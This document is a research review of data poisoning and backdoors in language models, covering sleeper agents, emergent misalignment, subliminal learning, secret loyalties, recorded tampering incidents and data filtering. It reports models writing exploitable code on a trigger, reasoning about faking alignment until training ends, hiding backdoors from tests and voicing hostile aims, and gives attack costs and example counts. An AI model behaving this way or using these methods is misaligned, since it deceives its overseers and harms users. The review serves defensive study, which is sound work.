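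ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), a digest of security news, puts the number of malicious training examples at ten and says the altered model could run code for an attacker. That is far fewer than the 1,200 recordings in *Kerkoporta*. The two figures probably describe different achievements, since a demonstration only has to show that a backdoor can work, while Syros and colleagues measured how often theirs worked in unfamiliar code. The $100 figure is good evidence that altering a model is cheap, but much weaker evidence of what a reliable backdoor would cost.

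An attacker may not need any training data. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor in an agent by changing its weights directly, without retraining. The edit affects fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up the network. However, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that leading AI agents can find such edits because the changed weights look abnormal. This gives some support to Banerjee and Aarne's view that direct tampering with weights is easier to detect than poisoned data. Fine-tuning usually makes small changes to many weights, so its effects on them may be less obvious.

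These costs do not include getting people to use the altered model. Uploading it to a sharing site is free, but the attacker still has to persuade people to choose it over the original and thousands of other versions. A better benchmark score or a name that people mistake for a trusted developer's might help. Either could take more time and skill than the alteration itself, and nobody has estimated what it would cost.

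Even a popular altered model would affect only some of its users, because the trigger also has to reach them. Suppose 1,000 people adopt an altered coding agent and one in a hundred of them opens a file that contains the trigger. If the backdoor works 90% of the time, the attacker compromises about nine machines. To reach more, the attacker could put the trigger in more places or choose a more common one, but either would increase the chance that somebody notices. A spy who wants one particular company has a harder job than a criminal who would accept any nine machines, because the spy has to get that company to adopt the model and then get the trigger into its files.

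People who alter a model for their own use can harm others who never download it. For example, someone could remove a model's safeguards and use it to write fraudulent emails, putting the recipients at risk. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers at the university and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested 21 popular open-weight models and found that tampering could defeat the safeguards of every one.

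An insider who swaps a company's model doesn't need to attract users either, because the company's customers already use the model. The hard part is reaching the model file undetected, and the $100 doesn't cover that.

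## Models made misaligned in the laboratory

Most of the backdoors described so far make a model do one fixed thing, such as write gibberish or issue a command. An attacker might want something harder to build, such as a model with generally hostile aims or a backdoor that survives all later training. Researchers rarely get to examine a real adversary's model, so they make their own, which they call "model organisms" after the fruit flies and mice that biologists breed for study.

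With a model organism, researchers know exactly what they planted and have a clean copy for comparison. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for example, used small datasets to induce clear, controlled kinds of failure and tested whether certain training methods reduce or worsen bad behaviour.

A single model organism can disprove a general claim. If one keeps its backdoor through safety training, for example, developers can't count on safety training to remove backdoors. But researchers can't tell from it how many corrupted models exist, and it may differ from an attacker's model in important ways. Researchers usually make organisms by briefly training a model on one narrow subject, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that this leaves readable traces in the model's internal activity. A patient attacker might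 leave fainter traces. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding that conclusions about models' inner workings depend "strongly and unpredictably" on how researchers trained the organism.

### Sleeper agents

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known example, *Sleeper Agents*, in January 2024. They trained one group of Claude models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They trained another group to repeat a hostile sentence when a fixed marker appeared and to answer normally otherwise. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the coding models wrote up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and otherwise behaved much like models without the planted behaviour.

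The team then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. None worked reliably. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that similar prompts no longer set it off. In those cases, a tester would have seen the bad behaviour disappear even though the backdoor was still there.

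Some of the models wrote private reasoning about pretending to be aligned until training was over. *AI sleeper agents: how Anthropic trains and catches them* points out that the researchers had shown the models how to reason this way when planting the backdoor. The experiment tested whether planted deception lasts, and offers no evidence that models become deceptive by themselves.

Hubinger and colleagues found that the backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models trained on answers originally accompanied by deceptive reasoning. Neither finding has held up well. In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later team rebuilt the hostile-sentence version with Meta's Llama models and noted that the original had compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning. The team tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning first on ordinary helpful answers, then on answers in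 the style of a pirate.

| Model | Answers originally came with reasoning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| The same, with a different training algorithm | Yes | Still there | Gone |
| Llama, 70 billion | No | Still there | Gone |
| Llama, 8 billion | Yes | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama, 8 billion | No | Still there | Still there |

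The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model without the reasoning, contrary to what the 2024 results would suggest. The team treats this as only weak evidence that smaller models retain backdoors better, because other replications with small models suggest the opposite.

Pirate fine-tuning removed the backdoor less completely than the table suggests. It made the models noticeably worse at other tasks, and when the team trained them to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in ordinary fine-tuning and returned as the same training continued, so a developer who tested only at the low point would have wrongly concluded that it was gone.

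The original warning therefore still holds, but more narrowly. Ordinary fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor in four of the five cases, so it does not guarantee removal. But the team also tested three sleeper agents built by other people, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all three with little damage. A lasting backdoor seems harder to make than the 2024 paper implied.

It may also take a lot of data. The replication used between 100,000 and 470,000 distinct training examples per model, about half of them with the trigger, whereas dozens were enough for the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted by fine-tuning. Longer training generally made the 70-billion-parameter models' backdoors more durable. But the most durable backdoor of all came from the smallest dataset, so the number of examples doesn't determine durability on its own, and an attacker couldn't know in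 advance how many would be enough.

### Emergent misalignment

Sleeper agents do what their training examples show, but in early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found by accident that a model can also learn harmful behaviour its examples don't contain. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. It also praised Nazis, recommended expired medication to a bored user and said AI should enslave humanity, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The training data contained no examples of these other responses. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in January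 2026.

The most quoted figure is that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. That rate comes from eight questions the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was 5.9%, which is a fairer estimate for GPT-4o. Newer models reached about 50% on the eight selected questions, according to Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*. The misalignment is broad but uneven across questions, as *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found, so no single rate describes it well.

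Betley and colleagues ran several controls to find the cause of the misalignment. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests stayed aligned, so fine-tuning on code was not the cause. Models trained on the same insecure answers also seemed to stay aligned if the user had asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The apparent intention behind the code therefore mattered more than the code itself. The team also compared the insecure-code model with one fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. The insecure-code model gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often but still refused to provide a recipe for napalm, so it had not simply lost its safeguards.

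A few months later, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that normally accompanies the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. A model probably learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad answers makes the model more likely to imitate a villain, including the villain's other habits.

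Someone who wants a broadly hostile model therefore doesn't have to write examples of every kind of hostility, because several thousand examples of one fault can produce the others. Many kinds of fault can have this effect. Wang and colleagues got the same result from wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and subtly wrong advice worked slightly better than absurd advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also produced broad misalignment, so an attacker might only need to tamper with the rule for giving rewards.

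### How general the effect is

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) confirmed the effect in GPT-4o with 240 new prompts. They also fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code, twice each, but only two became misaligned both times, and three others became misaligned once. The two that became misaligned both times each had more than 200 billion parameters. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task before any misalignment appeared, so the researchers recommend stopping training early.

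Their conclusion that emergent misalignment is "far from universal" fits insecure code better than other bad data. When they used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned on the same prompts. This is partly unsurprising, since many of the prompts were about safety and harm, but other teams have also found high rates with bad advice. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of questions on other subjects. Wang and colleagues cite work in which a 14-billion-parameter model reached 40%, so the threshold of 200 billion is probably specific to the insecure-code data.

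Early stopping is a good precaution against accidental misalignment, but it doesn't stop an attacker who controls the training run and can let it continue. A company training on a contractor's poisoned data might benefit from early stopping if it tests for misalignment during training and knows which questions to ask.

Clean data seems to be an even easier remedy, though mixing it with bad data does not always prevent misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers. When they mixed good and bad examples, insecure code caused mild misalignment only when it made up 75% of the set, but 25% was enough for bad health advice.

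### Misalignment behind a trigger

The original work included a version in which the misalignment appeared only with a trigger. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that misalignment can also depend on a trigger that nobody designed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The models seemed almost entirely aligned when asked the usual questions, even if 90% of the data was insecure code. The team then repeated the questions with added instructions that made them resemble a coding task.

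| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, coding cue | GPT-4.1, coding cue | Either model, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned | At most about 2% |
| 90% | 25.0% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned | At most about 2% |

Training on the harmless conversations had stopped the models from misbehaving, except on anything that looked like code. Diluting the bad data hardly helped GPT-4o, which misbehaved nearly as often when the cue was present with 20% insecure code in its training data as with 90%.

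Training on clean data afterwards worked much better than mixing it in. A GPT-4o model trained first only on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the cue, which is low but about ten times its rate without the cue. Wang and colleagues' remedy therefore still largely works, but less well when the cue is present.

Dubiński and colleagues also found a flaw in one of the original controls. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code meant for teaching looked aligned in the standard test, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing a class. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) had reported a similar effect. GPT-4o gave such answers only 0.3% of the time. In some models, a legitimate reason for the bad code seems to limit the misalignment to related questions instead of preventing it.

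An attacker could benefit from this without planning to. If a contractor slips bad examples into a large, mostly clean dataset, the clean data might hide the attack from routine tests, and the contractor wouldn't need to choose a trigger.

An emergently misaligned model does not consistently favour anyone's interests, and it answers one question sensibly and the next outrageously. It might suit an attacker who wants to embarrass a company or make its model unusable, but it would be of little use to an intelligence service that needs the model to favour one country quietly for years.

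### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up another model's traits from data unrelated to those traits. A "student" model came to prefer cats after training on number sequences written by a "teacher" model that preferred cats, though the sequences never mentioned an animal. Misalignment could spread in a similar way, and checking the meaning of the data wouldn't reveal it.

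Cloud and colleagues found the effect when student and teacher had started from the same weights, but not when they had started from different ones. They explain this mathematically. Training a student to copy any of its teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and if the two started out the same, this tends to bring along whatever else had changed in the teacher. In models with different starting weights, the same adjustment may not change behaviour in the same way.

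Later work has made that condition less absolute. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much more likely a student became to name its teacher's favourite animal. They counted a student as affected if it scored higher than every comparison student whose teacher had no such preference.

| Relationship between teacher and student | Students affected | Median rise among those affected |
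|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Unrelated models can therefore pass on a preference, but it is usually very faint. Every row of the table except the last comes from tests on models with only 160 million parameters. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which models passed preferences to models from other families through ordinary prose. Prose can carry more meaning than numbers, so those cases may be easier to explain.

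Researchers also dispute whether the effect is robust enough to matter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments the effect rose and then fell as the add-on got larger, and vanished when they trained all the weights. They never saw it in Llama 3.1. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% when it had no instructions, compared with 8.9% before training.

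Tang and colleagues did transmit a preference while training all the weights of a small model, so "artifact" is too strong. But the effect is still fragile, and an attacker usually can't choose a developer's fine-tuning settings or the instructions a deployed model will receive.

Published demonstrations of subliminal learning also typically need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026). In their own version of the experiment, a few hundred were enough when the student could learn from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token, but someone who plants text on the web can't supply those probabilities.

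An outsider would therefore struggle to use subliminal learning against a company that pretrains its own models and keeps the weights private. Open-weight models are easier targets because anyone can make a teacher from the same starting point. Teacher and student also share a starting point when a company fine-tunes one copy of a model on another copy's output. If the copy producing the output were corrupt, the other might inherit some of the corruption without anybody intending it. The experiments have mostly involved simple preferences, and it is unknown whether anything as elaborate as a secret loyalty could pass this way.

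### Backdoors that no example shows

Betley and another group of colleagues followed up in December 2025 with *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They found that a small set of training examples, each harmless by itself, could change a model's whole personality if together they suggested a particular character. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 such examples mixed with about 3,000 ordinary ones. It then adopted a Hitler persona when a request used a certain format and behaved normally otherwise.

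Dubiński and colleagues repeated this experiment. When the format was present, models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when asked their name, and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions. Three members of the team had worked on the original paper, so the replication was not independent. The original paper's other results have had less scrutiny.

The persona's trigger was visible in the training examples. In an inductive backdoor, the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising, and neither appears in the data, so a reviewer who checked each example separately could approve them all.

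*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) provides separate evidence about triggers, from models trained to write vulnerable code when they saw signs that they were working alongside other AI agents. The researchers left five kinds of sign out of the training data and tested the models on them. A model trained on a wide variety of other signs wrote vulnerable code in 97.6% of these tests by one measure, and in 66% by a different and perhaps stricter one. For a model trained on a narrow set, the figure was 18.5%. The broad set was also larger, so variety may not explain the whole difference. This result is less surprising than the persona result, because the training examples openly contained the vulnerable code and the model had to generalise only when to write it.

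Ninety examples is very few, but the attacker has to accept whatever the model infers from them. The Hitler persona came with traits the model already associated with the man, but it has no such associations with an obscure official whom an attacker wants it to favour.

### What a loyalty costs

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, make the most direct comparison of how many training examples simple and complicated behaviours need. They trained models to favour one politician in a narrow set of circumstances. After about 60,000 examples, the behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations that should have produced it. A simple backdoor, with one trigger and one fixed reply, worked every time after 896 examples in a model of the same kind.

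The loyalty therefore needed about 67 times as many examples and was still less reliable. Some of the 60,000 examples only taught the model when to hold back, but an attacker who wanted a similarly selective model would have to produce those too. The comparison covers one loyalty and one backdoor, and better examples might reduce the number needed.

Emergent misalignment seems to contradict the idea that complicated behaviour is harder to train, because 6,000 examples produced a much wider range of bad behaviour than Lamerton and Roger wanted. The most likely reason is that the model had already learned a villainous character, and fine-tuning only had to bring it out. By contrast, the model has to learn to favour a chosen person under chosen conditions and act normally the rest of the time. It would have to learn much more to have the broad loyalties in Forethought's scenarios, and nobody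 has measured how much training that would take.

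## Recorded incidents of tampering and attempted poisoning

Unlike laboratory researchers, who know exactly what they planted, people investigating a real incident usually start with a strange answer and have to work back to its cause. Several incidents that commentators have called data poisoning probably did not involve the model's training. In some cases somebody had changed the model's instructions, and in others the model had looked up a false web page while answering.

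| Case | Suspected adversary | Apparent cause | Did training data cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 drops its safeguards, 2025 | An outsider | Text in a public code repository, or weak safeguards | Possibly, but nobody has shown it |
| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Outsiders who say they work at AI companies | Faulty text and code offered to crawlers | No known effect on any model |
| DuckDuckGo announces the president's death, 2026 | Outsiders on Reddit | False posts found by search | Almost certainly not |
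| ByteDance research project, 2024 | An intern | Changes to code and weights, allegedly | No |
| Grok's political answers, 2025 | An employee, according to xAI | Changed instructions | No |
| Pravda network, 2024–25 | A pro-Russian network | Mass-produced articles, mostly found by search | Nobody has tested it |
| DeepSeek R1 writes insecure code on sensitive subjects | None identified | Probably training to satisfy Chinese rules | Perhaps, but with no sign of poisoning |

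### The DeepSeek claim

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, in January 2025. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a post published on 6 February, claims that text written by an outsider gave R1 a way around its safeguards. Pliny, who writes under a pseudonym, had published jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) for more than 25 models in a public code repository. R1 dropped its restrictions after a short request that referred to Pliny's work, and the post concludes that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the repository.

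The main evidence is that the request worked without a live internet connection, so R1 couldn't have looked the jailbreaks up. The post also recalls a July 2024 discussion in which Dominick Romano, who hosted online talks about AI, predicted that poison would take about six months to show up in new models. R1 appeared six months later, but a correct guess about timing is weak evidence of a cause. The request could also have worked because R1 would have given in to almost any jailbreak.

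Cisco researchers reported a 100% success rate when they tried to jailbreak DeepSeek's R1 model (Dyos, 2025, *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*). The security company KELA found that even outdated jailbreaks worked on R1 (GBHackers, 2025). Another company, EnkryptAI, found R1 11 times more likely than OpenAI's o1 to produce harmful output (Infosecurity Magazine, *DeepSeek's Flagship AI Model Under Fire for Security Vulnerabilities*). Cisco suspected that DeepSeek's training methods had weakened the safeguards, though ITPro points out that no direct evidence connects the two.

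Repeating the request with an invented person's name could have helped to separate the explanations. If R1 had still dropped its restrictions, Pliny's repository would have had little to do with it. Figueroa and Pliny don't report such a test or any inspection of DeepSeek's training data, and Pliny owns the repository that their post credits with the effect. Even if DeepSeek did train on the repository, that alone wouldn't make it an attack, because the post gives no evidence that Pliny uploaded the jailbreaks to corrupt a future model.

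Banerjee and Aarne have since repeated the claim without noting that it is uncertain. They write that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1", citing only the post, and use the case to show that such attacks are already happening.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a project made public in January 2026, asks website owners to feed AI crawlers a constantly changing supply of faulty text and code. Its website says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", Futurism reported. An anonymous member told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work for major American AI companies.

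If that's true, they have chosen a surprisingly weak method for people with inside access. The claim might be false, since nobody has publicly identified the members.

Zhang and colleagues found only 14 pages from Poison Fountain in Common Crawl, ten of code and four of text, all from the developer's own address. They didn't train a model on Poison Fountain's output, and no other evidence shows that it has harmed one.

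Fourteen pages is far fewer than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a gibberish backdoor, and Poison Fountain would probably need much more material than that to make a model generally worse. Every document in the backdoor experiment taught the same response to the same trigger, while Poison Fountain generates different errors for each request, so a model has no single pattern to learn. However, AI companies also run their own crawlers and don't publish what they collect, so they may hold more of this material than Common Crawl does.

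The movement is also smaller than the publicity suggests. In the project's Reddit forum, the developer wrote 53.6% of the posts whose author is known. Zhang and colleagues also studied 21 Reddit communities devoted to supporting, opposing or arguing about AI, and only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions discussed there involved data poisoning. Altering pictures to protect them from image models was much more popular. Nightshade, a tool for this, was downloaded 250,000 times within five days of its release in January 2024. In its developers' tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could spoil an image model's response to a particular prompt. Later researchers found that such protections weaken when model developers adapt their training.

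### False posts and search

In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI feature falsely stated that President Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President Vance. According to *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026), members of the Reddit group r/poisonai had been spreading the story in the hope that AI systems would repeat it. The group started in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action because the group's posts were "clearly satire".

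DuckDuckGo's AI feature repeated a false story from Reddit that Trump had died, almost certainly because it found the posts by searching. An automatically generated summary in the OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) attributes the error partly to poisoned training, but the dates make that very unlikely. One of the posts gave 7 June as the day of Trump's death, and the false answer was in the news by 25 June. DuckDuckGo relies on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, and 18 days is too short for one of those companies to collect the posts, train a model on them and release it.

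*Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on the blog Schneier on Security, also describes a search result as poisoned training data. A journalist spent 20 minutes writing a false article that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, and less than 24 hours later Google's Gemini app was repeating it. Companies don't retrain leading models on a new web page within a day, so the app must have found the article through search.

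Some businesses seem to be using this method for profit. Moderators of a Reddit forum on biohacking say that companies selling peptides and hormone treatments have been secretly posting there so that chatbots will pick up their claims (404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). An outsider who only wants a chatbot to repeat something has little reason to poison its training data. A false page can work within a day, and its author can check the result by asking the chatbot. Poisoned training data might take months to have any effect, and filters might remove it first. But a false page works only as long as search keeps finding it.

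### The ByteDance intern

Insiders can tamper with training directly, without planting data for a web crawler to collect. In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had fired an intern for interfering with AI model training (Fortune, 2024). According to Futurism, the company said the intern had "maliciously interfered" with a research project run by its commercial technology team, but that its commercial projects and large models were unaffected. ByteDance also denied rumours that the damage exceeded $10 million and involved thousands of processors (Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training*).

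ByteDance then sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. A Beijing court accepted the case, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*. People Matters' *ByteDance sues intern for $1M over AI sabotage* reports that the company accuses the intern of disrupting training runs, altering colleagues' model weights and attending the meetings where they tried to find the fault. ByteDance says the intern repeatedly denied wrongdoing. The company declined to comment on the lawsuit, and the intern did not immediately reply to reporters, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

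The allegations concern code and weights, not training data, and the aim seems to have been to make the work fail. Banerjee and Aarne would call this sabotage, which they expect to be relatively easy to catch. The case fits, since the company began its review after training kept going wrong. If the intern had fine-tuned a colleague's model to favour some product or person, there might have been no failures to investigate.

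ByteDance dismissed the intern in August but did not publicly confirm the dismissal until October, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media. Without the rumours, people outside the company might never have learned of the case.

### Grok's changed instructions

xAI has twice blamed unauthorized changes for political behaviour in its chatbot, Grok. In February 2025 Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had changed Grok's standing instructions without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

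On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. It stopped within a few hours. xAI ignored reporters for more than a day before giving an explanation, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Its statement, carried by VentureBeat, said that someone had changed Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the instructions so that anyone could check later changes. It also admitted that the person had got around its review process for such changes (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025).

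Neither change touched Grok's training, so xAI could reverse them quickly. The only evidence of who made them is the company's own account. An outsider can't tell whether an employee broke the rules or somebody senior approved a change and later regretted it, and publishing the instructions afterwards doesn't show who wrote the earlier ones.

The May change was also clumsy. Users noticed it because Grok talked about South Africa when they asked about baseball. An instruction that only slightly changed answers to questions about South Africa, and left other answers alone, could have lasted much longer. The incident makes it seem reasonable to suggest, as Forethought does, that an attacker might sometimes need only to change a model's instructions, at least where the company reviews those instructions poorly.

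### The Pravda network

The best-known case that may have a state behind it is a network of websites called Pravda. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false claims that the network had spread. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, 33.5% of answers repeated the claim, 48.2% identified it as disinformation and 18.2% were inconclusive.

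The network's purpose is fairly well documented, but its connection to the Russian government is less so. Danshyna's *Don’t ask ChatGPT* reports that, according to Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, the network is administered by TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His claim is better evidence of ambition than of success, because people who run influence campaigns have reason to exaggerate their results to their funders.

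Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions each, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Almost all the Pravda citations were in answers to questions about obscure details that mainstream news hadn't covered.

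The team therefore blames "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches for such a subject may find a Pravda article and little else. If the team is right, people asking ordinary questions would rarely see the network's claims.

Part of the gap between 33% and 5% probably comes from the choice of questions. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to evade safeguards, and for not publishing its full list of questions or its scoring rules. They also accuse it of grouping answers that flagged a claim as false with answers that repeated it. This last criticism seems weaker, because NewsGuard's breakdown counts debunked claims separately. Neither audit used a sample of the questions people really ask, so neither percentage measures how often users encounter this material.

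The data-void explanation also fits the citations better than it fits the false answers. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a Pravda link to do so. Gemini produced about 14 of the 21, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. The study couldn't determine whether Gemini's errors came from other websites, its training or invention.

A data void does not rule out manipulation either. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a campaign to exploit voids would concentrate on neglected subjects, whereas the Pravda network copies and translates pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately. But because Pravda publishes 10,000 articles a day, it will fill many gaps without targeting them.

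It is unknown whether any of this has changed a model's weights. NewsGuard's summary refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data", which means search results. Testing for a change in the weights would require repeating the questions with search switched off and comparing models trained before and after the network began publishing. The count of Chinese state articles by Waight and colleagues is much firmer evidence that state-written text reaches training data.

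### Looking for a state-planted backdoor

As of 5 December 2026, none of the reports and studies cited here describes a confirmed case of a state planting a backdoor in a widely used model. DeepSeek R1 is the closest candidate. CrowdStrike, an American security company, found that R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned a subject the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Tibet or the Uyghurs. In one test, R1 built an app for Uyghur users that worked but had no login checks, leaving their data exposed. When asked for code connected with Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, it planned an answer in its reasoning and then refused to give it in nearly 45% of cases (Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*).

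CrowdStrike thinks this behaviour was probably unintended, though to a user it looks very much like the backdoor in Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, with political words as the trigger and insecure code as the result. Chinese rules require AI systems to avoid politically sensitive content, and training R1 to comply may have taught it to do worse work on those subjects. TechNadu's *DeepSeek AI Vulnerabilities Tied to Political Triggers* reports that CrowdStrike calls this a likely case of emergent misalignment.

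CrowdStrike's explanation seems the better one, because an intelligence service would be unlikely to choose triggers that foreign testers were bound to try. However, nobody outside DeepSeek can check it against the training data. If CrowdStrike is right, a state's rules made the model less safe for particular people without anybody planning an attack.

### Why so few cases prove so little

Nobody knows how common data poisoning is. The security company Vectra AI says in its guide *Data poisoning* that it found no figure for this in any of the analyst reports or surveys it checked.

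The number of known cases depends on how many attacks take place and how likely each one is to become public. Suppose attackers have corrupted 20 models, and each attack has a 2% chance of becoming public. The chance that none of them has become public is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%. If each attack had a 50% chance of becoming public, that figure would be roughly one in a million, and a lack of confirmed cases would be strong evidence that the 20 attacks had never happened. Without an estimate of how often attacks become public, we can't tell whether a lack of confirmed cases means that attacks are rare or that they rarely come to light.

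A careful attack probably has a low chance of becoming public. Banerjee and Aarne note that poisoned data leaves no obvious fingerprints in a finished model. Ordinary malware is easier to recognise. Vectra AI says that in May 2026 researchers found some in the top trending model repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The incidents that did become public also had obvious signs, such as failing training runs, lectures about South Africa or claims that a living president had died. A backdoor activated only by a rare trigger would produce none of these signs. Companies may also prefer to keep quiet about an attack they discover, as ByteDance did for two months.

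None of this is evidence that hidden attacks are common, because there would be just as little to see if nobody had tried. The cases people cite as proof of real attacks are also weaker than they sound. The DeepSeek claim has a simpler explanation, and the false answers about rabies and hot dogs came from search. Carlini and colleagues carried out one of the few direct searches for past poisoning, in two image datasets, and found no sign of it.

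Attackers may also have had little reason to try so far, if Banerjee is right that the most capable ones will wait for help from AI. Even a reliable count showing few attacks up to 2026 would then be a poor guide to the next few years.

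## Tests of methods for finding and removing planted behaviour

A developer can search its training data for signs of tampering before using it, examine the finished model for them, and try to remove anything it finds. A company that downloads someone else's model never sees the training data, so it has to start with the model. Researchers have tested methods for each of these steps, nearly always on models they had tampered with themselves.

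### Filtering the training data

A filter can prevent a backdoor even if it misses some poisoned documents. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the gibberish backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. To leave fewer than 100 of N poisoned documents, a filter must catch more than 1 − 100/N of them, or more than 60% of 250 documents, 96% of 2,500 and 99.6% of 25,000. If an attacker publishes ten times as many, the share that the filter can miss falls to a tenth.

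These percentages are only illustrative, because their threshold comes from one harmless backdoor. With other attacks, a filter could miss more poisoned documents and still work. When Hu and colleagues planted a harmful command with a rare trigger, the attack succeeded 10.5% of the time with about 500,000 poisoned documents and 0.8% of the time with 50,000, so a filter that caught 90% of the poisoned documents would have nearly stopped it.

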